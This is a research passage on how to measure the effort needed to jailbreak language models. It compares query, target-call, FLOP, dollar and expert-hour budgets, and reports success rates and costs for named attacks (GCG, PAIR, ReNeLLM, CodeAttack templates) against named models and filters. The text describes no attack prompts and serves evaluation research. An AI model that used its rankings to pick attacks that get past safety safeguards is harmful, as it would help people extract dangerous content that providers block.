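Queries are harder to count than they look because papers use the word for very different things. In *Risk Under Pressure*, every attack gets ten queries per request. For a template attack, a query is one message to the model. For GCG, it is one search step, which computes a gradient and runs 128 candidate suffixes through the target before requesting an answer. Ten GCG queries therefore include 1,280 trial runs. A developer would see none of them, because GCG has to run on the attacker's own copy of the weights.

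He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, use a stricter unit, the target call. They count one call for every answer that the attacked model generates independently, including refusals, answers blocked by a provider's filter, answers to warm-up calls, and each answer in a batch. They keep a separate tally of calls to the attacking model, which writes the attacker's prompts. Calls to a judge don't count towards the budget.

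They chose target calls because every black-box attack has to make them and a tester can count them even if the developer keeps the model's size secret. Providers also limit how fast users can make these calls, and may close the account of someone who keeps sending harmful requests.

How much extra calls help depends on how evenly the difficulty is spread over the requests. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single call succeeds on request $i$, and $\bar{p}$ the average over all $n$ requests. Write ASR@$B$ for the attack success rate with at most $B$ target calls per request. If the calls are independent,

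$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR@}B] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^B\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^B.$$

The two sides are equal if all requests are equally hard. If some are harder than others, the left side is smaller for more than one call, because the easy requests succeed early and most of the extra calls go to requests that rarely succeed.

A success rate at one query budget is a poor guide to the rate at another, so readers of a paper that reports a single figure can't work out the rest. Best-of-N, for example, is an attack that repeats a request with random changes to its characters, such as switched capitals. With one call it succeeded 9.2% of the time, averaged over five models. If every request had had a 9.2% chance on every model, ten calls would have given 62% and a hundred calls almost 100%. He et al. measured 38.4% and 78.6%.

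### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

To see how much unequal budgets had distorted earlier comparisons, He and colleagues ran eleven published attacks with up to 100 target calls per request. The targets were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) and GPT-4o. Three of the attacks use a handful of fixed templates, and one is Best-of-N. The other seven use a language model to help write the prompts, and the researchers gave all seven the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 4 judged the answers, and an attack stopped at its first success.

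The table shows five of the attacks on the requests from JailbreakBench, averaged over the five targets.

| Target calls per request | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

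TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts, is nine points ahead of Best-of-N at five calls and seven points behind at a hundred. Among the eight attacks that can use all 100 calls, PAIR is last with one call, third with five and sixth with a hundred. So two papers with different call budgets could rank PAIR and Best-of-N in opposite orders and both be right. However, ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it in a scenario, leads at every budget in the table.

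Small gaps in such a table mean little. When the researchers recomputed the curves for two of the targets on 2,000 random resamples of the HarmBench requests, the curves kept their overall shapes, but the intervals for some attacks overlapped. Resampling also doesn't account for variation between runs of a randomised attack or for the judge's mistakes.

Old templates did surprisingly well. A single template from CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming exercise, succeeded on 62% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B with one call. Together, the eight CodeAttack templates averaged 90.7% across the five targets. Only ReNeLLM did better, and it had 100 calls available. A count of calls leaves out the work people did to write the CodeAttack templates by hand.

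A limit on target calls also favors attacks that rely more on calls to other models. ReNeLLM checks every rewritten prompt before sending it and tries again if the check fails. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 60% success with one target call but needed about 17 calls to the attacking model on average. PAIR needed 13 target calls but only seven attacker calls to reach the same rate. At 90% success, ReNeLLM used four target calls and 30 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming used 82 target calls and 20 attacker calls. Which attack is more efficient depends on whether the attacker is short of access to the target or of their own computing power.

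Attackers that make the same number of calls aren't necessarily equally capable either. Replacing the attacking model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a Mistral model of the same size raised AutoDAN's average success rate on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%. Success rates for the other six attacks that depend on a language model changed by about five points at most. A threat model that states a number of calls would also have to name the attacking model.

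The ranking did not hold up well on newer models. With 20 calls against GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Best-of-N had an average success rate of 7%, while TAP and ReNeLLM both averaged about 35%, so ReNeLLM had lost its large lead. ReCode, a new attack that He and colleagues assembled from components that had done well in the first experiment, averaged 70%. It succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5 and 46% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its designers also designed the test, so an independent replication would be useful.

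This second experiment used GPT-4o as the judge and counted only its top score as a success. The change of judge probably doesn't explain the new ranking. Both judges scored CodeAttack's eight templates on the two GPT-OSS models, and the stricter one lowered the success rate only from 89% to 86% on the smaller model and from 82% to 76% on the larger.

A target call is still a crude unit, since a many-shot prompt of 70,000 tokens counts as one call and so does a one-line question. He and colleagues acknowledge that the unit ignores the number of tokens, the price of access and the work of writing templates, and their protocol doesn't yet cover conversations of several turns. They also don't explain why they chose 100 calls, or 20.

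### Counting the attacker's computation

A budget in FLOPs can cover the target, the attacking model and the gradient search on one scale. Running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes about

$$C_{\mathrm{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

operations, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass that yields a gradient costs about twice as much. *Risk Under Pressure* uses these estimates to price one step of three attacks. The first picks one of eight fixed disguises at random for each attempt, the second is PAIR and the third is GCG:

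$$c_{\mathrm{template}} = 2N_M L_{\mathrm{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\mathrm{PAIR}} = c_{\mathrm{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{\mathrm{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\mathrm{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\mathrm{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$N_M$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ are the sizes of the target, the judge and the attacking model. $L_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the length of the target's answer, and $L_J$ is the length of the text the judge reads. $L_A$ is the length of the text the attacking model reads and writes, and $L_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the length of the request with its suffix. The 128 is the number of candidate suffixes, and the 3 accounts for the backward pass and some overhead.

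Suppose the target has 7 billion parameters, the request and suffix total 100 tokens, and the answer is 250 tokens long. One step of GCG's search then takes $131 \times 2 \times 7\times10^9 \times 100 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or about 183 TFLOPs (a TFLOP here is $10^{12}$ operations). Generating the answer takes 3.5 TFLOPs. If attacks are measured in queries, this step counts the same as sending one template, although the search alone takes about fifty times as much computation as generating the answer.

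The formulas also count the compute the target uses to generate tokens but not to read the prompt. This omission matters little for a short template but would badly undercount the compute for a many-shot attack. The formulas include the judge's compute for every attack, though a person could read the answer instead. With the average lengths reported in the paper, one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 32 TFLOPs, more than several of the paper's totals for whole attacks. The printed formulas are therefore inconsistent with the totals, and the results below are more useful for comparing attacks than as absolute measures of compute.

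A risk-compute curve shows how an attack's success rate grows with the compute used. For each query budget $\lambda$, the tester calculates the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within $\lambda$ steps and the average number of FLOPs used per request so far. Each pair of values gives one point on the curve.

Suppose there are ten requests and each step takes 4 TFLOPs. Three requests succeed at the first step, two more succeed at the second, and the other five never succeed. After one step, the risk is 30% and the average compute per request is 4 TFLOPs. After two steps, the risk is 50%. The three early successes used 4 TFLOPs each and the other seven requests used 8 TFLOPs each, so the average is $(3 \times 4 + 7 \times 8)/10 = 6.8$ TFLOPs.

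The figure 6.8 is the paper's "compute to 50% risk", written $C_{@0.5}$. It is the average compute used per request at the smallest query budget at which the attack breaks half of the requests. If an attack never breaks half of them within its budget, the paper sets $C_{@0.5}$ to infinity. Because the paper tests only budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 queries, an attack that first breaks half of the requests at five queries is recorded as doing so at six.

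A second measure, average efficiency, uses the whole curve. The paper defines it as the area under the curve divided by the largest average cost:

$$\mathrm{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar{C}_{\max}} \int R \, d\bar{C}.$$

Here $R$ is the risk and $\bar{C}$ the average compute. As written, the formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the reported values are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation presumably divides by compute again. Either way, a higher value means an attacker gets more successes from a small compute budget, and the measure still distinguishes between attacks that never reach 50%.

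### Three attacks on nine models

The table gives the main results on 200 requests from HarmBench, averaged over ten runs. Tulu 3 is a family of open models with a version available after each stage of training: fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), then training on preferences between answers (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety.

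| Model | TFLOPs to 50% risk: GCG | PAIR | Templates | ASR after ten queries: GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
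| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

On Qwen2.5 7B, which attack is better depends on whether queries or computation are counted. PAIR has the higher success rate after ten queries, 97% against 94% for the templates, but it needs 1.7 times as much computation to break half of the requests, partly because each step includes a call to the attacking model. PAIR therefore suits an attacker with ten queries and plenty of hardware, while the templates suit one who wants only a few answers with little computation. The result on JailbreakBench is similar, with success rates of 94% for PAIR and 93% for the templates, and computation of 48.3 and 23.2 TFLOPs.

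For Tulu 3 the two measures mostly agree. The SFT version resists best, and the later stages of training make the model easier to attack. The template attack's success rate climbs from 50% to 67% and then 90%, while the compute it needs falls from 52.4 to 40.9 and then 25.7 TFLOPs, so counting FLOPs adds detail to a pattern the success rates already show. The 52.4 figure is fragile because the template attack only just reached 50% on the SFT model, with an uncertainty of two percentage points, and a result of 49% would have made the figure infinite. Average efficiency is more informative for the SFT model. GCG and PAIR both fall short of 50%, but PAIR yields seven times as much risk per TFLOP as GCG.

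Attacking a larger model takes more compute partly because the model itself takes more compute to run. GCG needs 20 times as many FLOPs against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5B version, but most of that increase comes from running the bigger target, which takes about 14 times as many operations per token. The templates need only 2.8 times as many FLOPs. *Risk Under Pressure* concludes that size protects well against GCG but poorly against attacks that need little compute. GCG's fall in success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence than the rise in FLOPs that the larger model is harder to break. If the target is behind a public interface, the developer runs it, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the target's share of the FLOPs.

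Safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to attack with PAIR but easier to attack with GCG. The compute PAIR needed to reach a 50% success rate rose from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs, and its success rate after ten queries fell from 98% to 75%. The templates also needed slightly more compute. GCG never reached 50% on the original model but reached it at 189 TFLOPs on the safety-trained version, SafeRL. The paper suggests that SafeRL's developers trained it on attacks in natural language, so it hadn't learned to resist GCG's strange suffixes. That might explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but it is less clear why it would make the model more vulnerable, and the paper doesn't test the explanation.

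Averages over all requests also hide differences between kinds of harm. For the SafeRL model, the work needed to reach 50% with templates varied about five-fold, and was greatest for harassment and least for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, templates were more efficient against SafeRL than against the original model. A single work factor can therefore overstate a model's protection against particular crimes.

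The experiments in *Risk Under Pressure* cover a small part of what a developer would need to know. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, none of the targets is a commercial system, and none of the attacks adapts to a defence. "Not reached" means not reached within ten steps. GCG was allowed 1,280 candidates, whereas Boreiko and colleagues ran it for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 in total. A search of that size might well break the models that GCG failed to break here.

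Another weakness is that a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged every case, and it was given the attacker's rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one of the paper's examples of success, PAIR's nine rewrites turned a question about downloading pirated files without getting caught into one about sharing open-source software. The target gave a harmless answer, and the judge recorded a jailbreak. Such errors would inflate PAIR's success rate more than that of the templates, which never change the substance of the request, so PAIR's three-point lead on Qwen2.5 7B may not be real.

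### Calls and FLOPs bound different attackers

He et al. object that a FLOP count combines resources that an attacker can't exchange for one another, and that outsiders can't calculate it for a closed model. Two attacks with the same FLOP count may carry very different risks of detection, depending on how much of the computation runs on the target model.

A transferred attack shows how a limit on queries differs from a limit on computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* searched for GCG suffixes on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and the success rate levelled off after the first few steps. An attacker using this method can search for hours without contacting the target, so a limit on target queries barely restricts the search. A limit on FLOPs would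 restrict it, but no developer can enforce one on an attacker's hardware.

Developers can limit calls to their own service, at least for each account. A call budget, like the fluency limit, therefore describes a control that someone actually operates, although the control is weaker if one person can open many accounts. No such limit applies to a model whose weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can call the model as often as they like. FLOPs are the more natural unit for public weights because attackers supply their own computation.

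### Prompts that somebody else has found

Boreiko and colleagues also report FLOPs, but they point out that an attack copied from a list of working jailbreaks counts as zero FLOPs because it involves no search. Attacks are often undercounted in less obvious ways. For example, PRS and AutoDAN start from templates and suffixes that someone prepared in advance, and no reported total includes the work of preparing them.

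Finding a prompt and using it again are separate costs. If finding it takes $D$ FLOPs, each use takes $r$, and attackers use it $m$ times altogether, the average cost of a harmful answer is

$$\frac{D}{m} + r.$$

Under the fluency limit, PRS used a median of $5.17 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs on Llama 2 7B. Generating one 512-token answer with a model of that size takes about $7 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, so the search uses as much compute as roughly 7,000 answers. For an attacker who needs only one answer, $D$ is nearly all of the compute, but if the prompt spreads to 100,000 users, the search adds only about 7% to the compute for each answer.

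Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made prompts quickly lose their usefulness, because developers are likely to train newer models against them. Results for CodeAttack's 2024 templates partly support this. All eight templates together succeeded on 97% of JailbreakBench requests against GPT-4o, 33% against GPT-5, and 11% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge for GPT-4o was more lenient, but hardly by enough to explain such a drop. Even so, an 11% success rate is useful to an attacker who doesn't mind which requests succeed, since it takes only eight messages per request and no computation of the attacker's own.

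Published methods seem to keep working longer than fixed texts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied the order in which a tester should try 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had rebuilt from papers. The simplest rule was to sort them by their success rates on a separate set of 50 requests. Against GPT-5.2, without added defences, the first attack on the list succeeded on 36% of the JailbreakBench requests, the first three on 69% and the first five on 77%. The attacker in this experiment invented no new methods, though some of the attacks write a new prompt for each request, and an attempt can take more than one call.

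Knowledge of which attacks work also becomes less useful when a developer changes the defence. When the Backtranslation defence was placed in front of GPT-5.2, an order that GPT-4o had adjusted to each request beat the purely historical order by 19 percentage points on the first attempt, compared with only three points without the defence. Copying an attack therefore takes the least effort against an undefended model that many people have already attacked.

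A limit on computation therefore needs a rule about what the attacker has at the start. The rule could give every attacker the same dated collection of public attacks and count only the computation they use beyond it. That would treat all attackers alike, but the computation measured for a successful attack would fall whenever someone published a better one, even if the model stayed the same. The measure would still omit the human labour that went into the collection, because that labour can't be expressed in FLOPs.

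### Does a higher cost make a model more robust?

*Risk Under Pressure* and Boreiko and colleagues disagree about what it shows when an attack takes a lot of computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that real attackers have limited computing power and choose attacks by their return, so making jailbreaks take more computing power could work as well as making them rare. On this view, a defender can aim to make jailbreaks take enough computing power to deter realistic attackers, without needing perfect robustness.

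Boreiko and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they compared the resources needed to adapt PRS to their word-pair filter and to a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity.

| Filter | ASR of the adapted attack | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $3.42 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Word-pair counts | 62% | $5.17 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Llama 2's own perplexity | 62% | $2.34 \times 10^{17}$ |

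The attack succeeds equally often against both filters, but it takes 4.5 times as much computing power against the second. The attacker has to run a language model to check a candidate against the second filter, whereas the first requires only looking up a few numbers in a table. Boreiko and colleagues call the extra protection a false sense of robustness. In their view, the second filter removes no weakness and only makes weaknesses harder to find for researchers with a fixed budget.

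Earlier researchers had little success adapting attacks to perplexity filters of the second kind, which made the filters look strong. The 62% came later, from a stronger attack with a better search. If the large resources needed for testing had kept people from trying again, the filter would still look strong.

The two sides assume different attackers. *Risk Under Pressure* assumes an attacker who pays for each jailbreak, compares the cost with the benefit, and gives up or moves on if it isn't worth it. The argument works best for ordinary crime with modest returns. It also requires that the tested attacks be close to the cheapest available and that attackers cannot share what they find. Boreiko and colleagues seem to assume an attacker who will eventually have more computing power, or a cleverer search, than the people who tested the defence. Nasr and colleagues assume the same when they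 give their attacks large budgets. Such an attacker may need only one success and may share it with others.

Their positions are closer than the phrase "false sense of robustness" suggests. Boreiko and colleagues themselves list total FLOPs among the layers of defence in their threat model, because some attacks need a prohibitive amount of computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* concedes that adaptive attacks, which it didn't test, would probably lower its estimates of the compute an attacker needs. A risk-compute curve for each filter could accommodate both views, since the second filter's curve would lie further to the right but climb to the same 62%. The second filter would hinder only attackers whose compute budget falls in the gap between the curves.

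The number of attackers this describes depends on the size of the gap, which is small here. In a cipher, adding three bits to the key multiplies the attacker's work by eight, and standard keys have 128 bits or more. The attacks in the HarmBench experiments also took little computation by everyday standards. GCG, which needed the most computation of the three, took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor for all 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request.

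So Boreiko and colleagues have the stronger argument about this filter, but their objection doesn't apply to every defence that makes attacks take more computation. If a defence made attacks take a million times as much computation, if each new request required a new search, and if skilled people had tried for years to find a shortcut, it would make little sense to call that false security, because ciphers are secure in the same way. No published jailbreak defence has met all three conditions. For now, a measurement of the computation needed to break a defence is best read as the amount used by the most efficient attack tried so far.

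## Can the attacker be bounded by money or expert time?

A limit on hours or money can cover the human labour that a FLOP count leaves out. Testers of deployed systems need some such graded measure because they nearly always find an attack that works. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of tests on leading models by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the government. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. If every system has one, a yes-or-no test can't rank them, but the amount of work needed to find one might.

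### Why the unit is a reusable jailbreak

Most of the crimes that worry developers require more than one answer from a model. For this reason, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, focuses on universal jailbreaks. A single toxic output is a minor failure, but a universal jailbreak lets someone keep getting accurate, harmful information throughout a long project.

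The economics support the same conclusion. Suppose a project needs 50 answers. An attacker who spends three hours on a new trick for each answer needs 150 hours, while one who finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours can use it for all 50. The attacker does the seven-hour search only once, as with the search computation in the previous section.

Requiring success across many requests also removes some luck, since a harmful answer to one request may never come again.

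### A price in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation FAR.AI, put a dollar price on finding a universal jailbreak. They tested the flagship models of four companies through their public interfaces in June and July 2026, using 72 harmful requests in each of five domains. Half of the requests are technical questions with no stated motive, and half are openly malicious.

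The attacks combine techniques from a fixed set of 67, such as personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. There are more than $10^8$ valid combinations, and the researchers drew 1,000 of them at random. A combination counts as universal in a domain if it works on at least $\tau = 75\%$ of the requests there.

The price assumes an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order. This attacker first screens each one on $K_1 = 8$ requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Survivors get a full test on $K_{\text{stat}} = 103$ requests, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation. It is the smallest sample for which a candidate with a true success rate of 75% passes by luck at most 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 85% passes at least 80% of the time. The expected cost is

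$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K_{\text{stat}} - K_1)\big] \cdot \frac{|V|}{\sum_v s_v q_v} \cdot \kappa.$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, $s_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes the screen, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of these chances. $q_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes the full test, and $|V|$ is the number of candidates. The bracket is the expected number of attempts per candidate, and the fraction is the expected number of candidates. The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and grows when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other. A second, blind attacker skips the screen and gives every candidate the full test.

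In an example with invented numbers, an attempt costs 2 cents and the pool holds 1,000 candidates. Twenty always pass both tests, 80 pass the screen but always fail the full test, and 900 fail the screen. One candidate in ten passes the screen, so the average candidate uses 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or 35 cents. The attacker tries 1,000/20 = 50 candidates on average to find a success, which costs \$17.50. If the 20 successes overlap so much that they count as only ten, the factor for near-copies is 2 and the reported price is \$35, compared with \$206 for the blind attacker.

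These are the prices that Timm and colleagues report:

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screen | \$102 | >\$14,200 | \$136 | \$164 | \$206 |
| Grok 4.5, blind | \$719 | >\$14,200 | \$838 | \$925 | \$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | \$307 | >\$14,200 | \$393 | \$316 | \$581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind | \$3,300 | >\$14,200 | \$2,800 | \$1,900 | \$6,200 |
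| Claude Fable 5, either | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, either | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 | >\$14,200 |

Entries marked ">" are lower bounds, used where no candidate was universal. The report's headline prices, \$58 for Grok and \$278 for Gemini, are simpler averages that divide the money spent on random candidates by the number of universal jailbreaks found (63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini). Total spending was therefore only about \$3,700 on Grok and \$5,000 on Gemini.

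The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts because it held when Timm and colleagues varied the size and strictness of the screen, $\tau$, and the precision of the full test. Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, and they never found a universal jailbreak for the other two.

### What the price depends on besides the safeguards

The formula's price falls as $\tau$ rises from 60% to 90%, even though a more reliable jailbreak can't be easier to find, because any jailbreak that works on 90% of requests also works on 60%. Timm and colleagues explain that a stricter bar takes fewer requests to confirm. By their formula, the full test needs 142 requests at 60% and only 25 at 90%. Much of the price is therefore the cost of statistical proof, and a real attacker may accept less proof.

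The correction for near-copies doesn't fit the attacker it is meant to describe either. An attacker who draws candidates at random finds one of 20 versions of the same trick as quickly as one of 20 different tricks. In the invented example, they would spend \$17.50 on average, not \$35. The correction makes more sense for a developer, who may be able to block all 20 versions with one fix.

The bound of \$14,200 needs even more care. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, we can be 95% confident that the true share of universal candidates is below about 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then need at least 333 attempts on average. But if the share were exactly 3 in 1,000, one attacker in four would succeed within 96 attempts. The bound is also presumably a common ceiling, because it is identical for all four models even though the formula uses each model's own price per attempt.

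The biology column may be empty partly because the automatic judge missed successful answers. Compared with human labels, it missed a third of them in biology and 11% in cyber. Misses at the biology rate could push a working jailbreak below the 75% bar. They can't be spread evenly across candidates, because then even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%, and the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, "none found" is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber.

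Skill changes the result far more than any of these details. One experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks a system to test it) assembled another 500 candidates from the same stock of techniques, without tuning them to a particular model. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random candidates. Someone with this experience would expect to need one or two tries against Grok, while a random search would need about 16.

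The price doesn't include the red-teamer's experience or the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and say the figures show only relative difficulty for attackers who lack the toolkit. The price would also halve if a provider halved its charges and left its safeguards unchanged.

### A finite pool is a limit on inputs

The dollar metric limits the permitted set $C$ as well as the attacker's effort. For each harmful request, the attacker may send only prompts that the 67 techniques can produce. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them across the whole test would cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The metric is therefore least informative about the models with the best results.

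GPT-5.5 illustrates how large the gap can be. Timm and colleagues tested it at the end of June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber. Earlier in the year, AISI's experts had developed one for cyber requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At an assumed wage of \$200 an hour, that work would cost \$1,200. For two newer models, the price is above \$14,200 by the same method that found nothing on GPT-5.5.

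The two tests don't contradict each other. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI's finding, so the model may have been harder to break by June. But a model can also withstand a fixed pool of jailbreaks even if an expert could find one outside the pool in less than a day.

Timm and colleagues rightly call their test a minimal standard, which a secure model must pass but an insecure one may pass too. They plan to revise it and will have to, because developers can train models to resist a published list of techniques without making them safer against other attacks.

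### Bounties and human hours

Human testers aren't limited to a fixed list of attacks. In 2022, before chatbots were widespread, Redwood Research measured how long contractors took to get descriptions of injuries past a filter on a story-writing model. Training the filter on earlier attacks raised the time per failure from 13 to 26 minutes for contractors with a software aid, and from 20 to 44 minutes for those without it. These times are for finding a single failure, not a reusable method.

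*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise at Anthropic. It tested four versions of a filter system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received access to the protected model and eight target questions, and looked for one strategy that would get the model to answer all of them.

A language model scored each answer against a list of key facts. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that answered more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Participants self-reported how long it took to develop a strategy. Anthropic paid more for strategies that answered more questions, with a maximum of \$25,000 to \$35,000 depending on the campaign.

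| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Strategies that answered all eight | Reported development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
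| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 30 hours |

Cunningham and colleagues rely mainly on findings per query, because the four systems received different amounts of testing. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 findings on average. If findings are independent, that many queries would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

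Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with scoring lists, and shifted the rewards towards more universal strategies. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later systems' results more impressive. But a zero in the table covers only the bounty programme's participants. Skilled red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

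The final system also shows that "hours to a jailbreak" can have two very different meanings. The person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work. All participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The first number leaves out everyone who tried and failed, while the second includes them. If people succeed at a constant rate, the usual estimate of the average time per success is

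$$\hat{m} = \frac{\text{total hours of all participants}}{\text{number of successes}},$$

which gives 1,736 hours here, or 58 times the finder's own figure. For strategies that answer all eight questions there were no successes. The rule behind the \$14,200 bound then gives an average of at least about 580 hours, with 95% confidence. Success rates surely aren't constant, since people learn and differ in talent, so this is an estimate for a crowd like this one and not for its best member.

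The two counts of hours also come from different sources. Participants stated their own development time, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total from records of when people used the system, which may leave out time spent thinking away from the keyboard. The participants sent about 114 queries per recorded hour, nearly two a minute, so at least some of them probably used scripts.

A bounty also affects who takes part. Even if the single finding on the final system had earned the full \$35,000, the group would have made about \$20 per hour of work. Many people with the right skills can earn more elsewhere. A criminal or a government may value the jailbreak at far more than \$35,000, and some hobbyists would do the work for nothing. So an unclaimed bounty doesn't show that a jailbreak costs more than the prize.

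### Expert hours at AISI and in system cards

AISI's best-known figures compare how two systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, handled requests about biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

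The improvement is real, but the factor of 40 mixes two kinds of work, because the experts found and applied a publicly known attack in the first test and had to invent one in the second. Ten minutes is therefore roughly how long it takes to reuse a jailbreak, while seven hours is how long it takes to discover one. If someone published the second jailbreak, other attackers could use it in minutes until the developer fixed the problem.

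The figures vary just as widely at a single point in time. Davies reports that breaking one model took about five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the differences mainly to how much companies invest in protecting a particular domain, and only slightly to how capable the model is. He calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

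A more recent figure is the six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder adds that OpenAI later updated the safeguards and that AISI could not verify the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates.

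Expert hours include a growing amount of machine work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, when one system refused a request, AISI's team used its own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it complied. With better tools, an expert can do the same job in less time, so robustness measured in expert hours would fall even though the model had not changed.

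System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also use other units. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time for automatic searches for universal jailbreaks. A single processor would need about 80 years for this. The figure measures the defender's effort, however, and an attacker might need only an afternoon to stumble on a gap that the search missed.

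OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead counts attempts. The model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and OpenAI plots the pass rate against $n$. The plot is close to the risk curve $R_D(B)$, although it covers only the attackers that OpenAI built. OpenAI tested the model without the filters that protect it in public use, so the curve can't be converted into the hours an outsider would need.

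### How a safety case uses the figure

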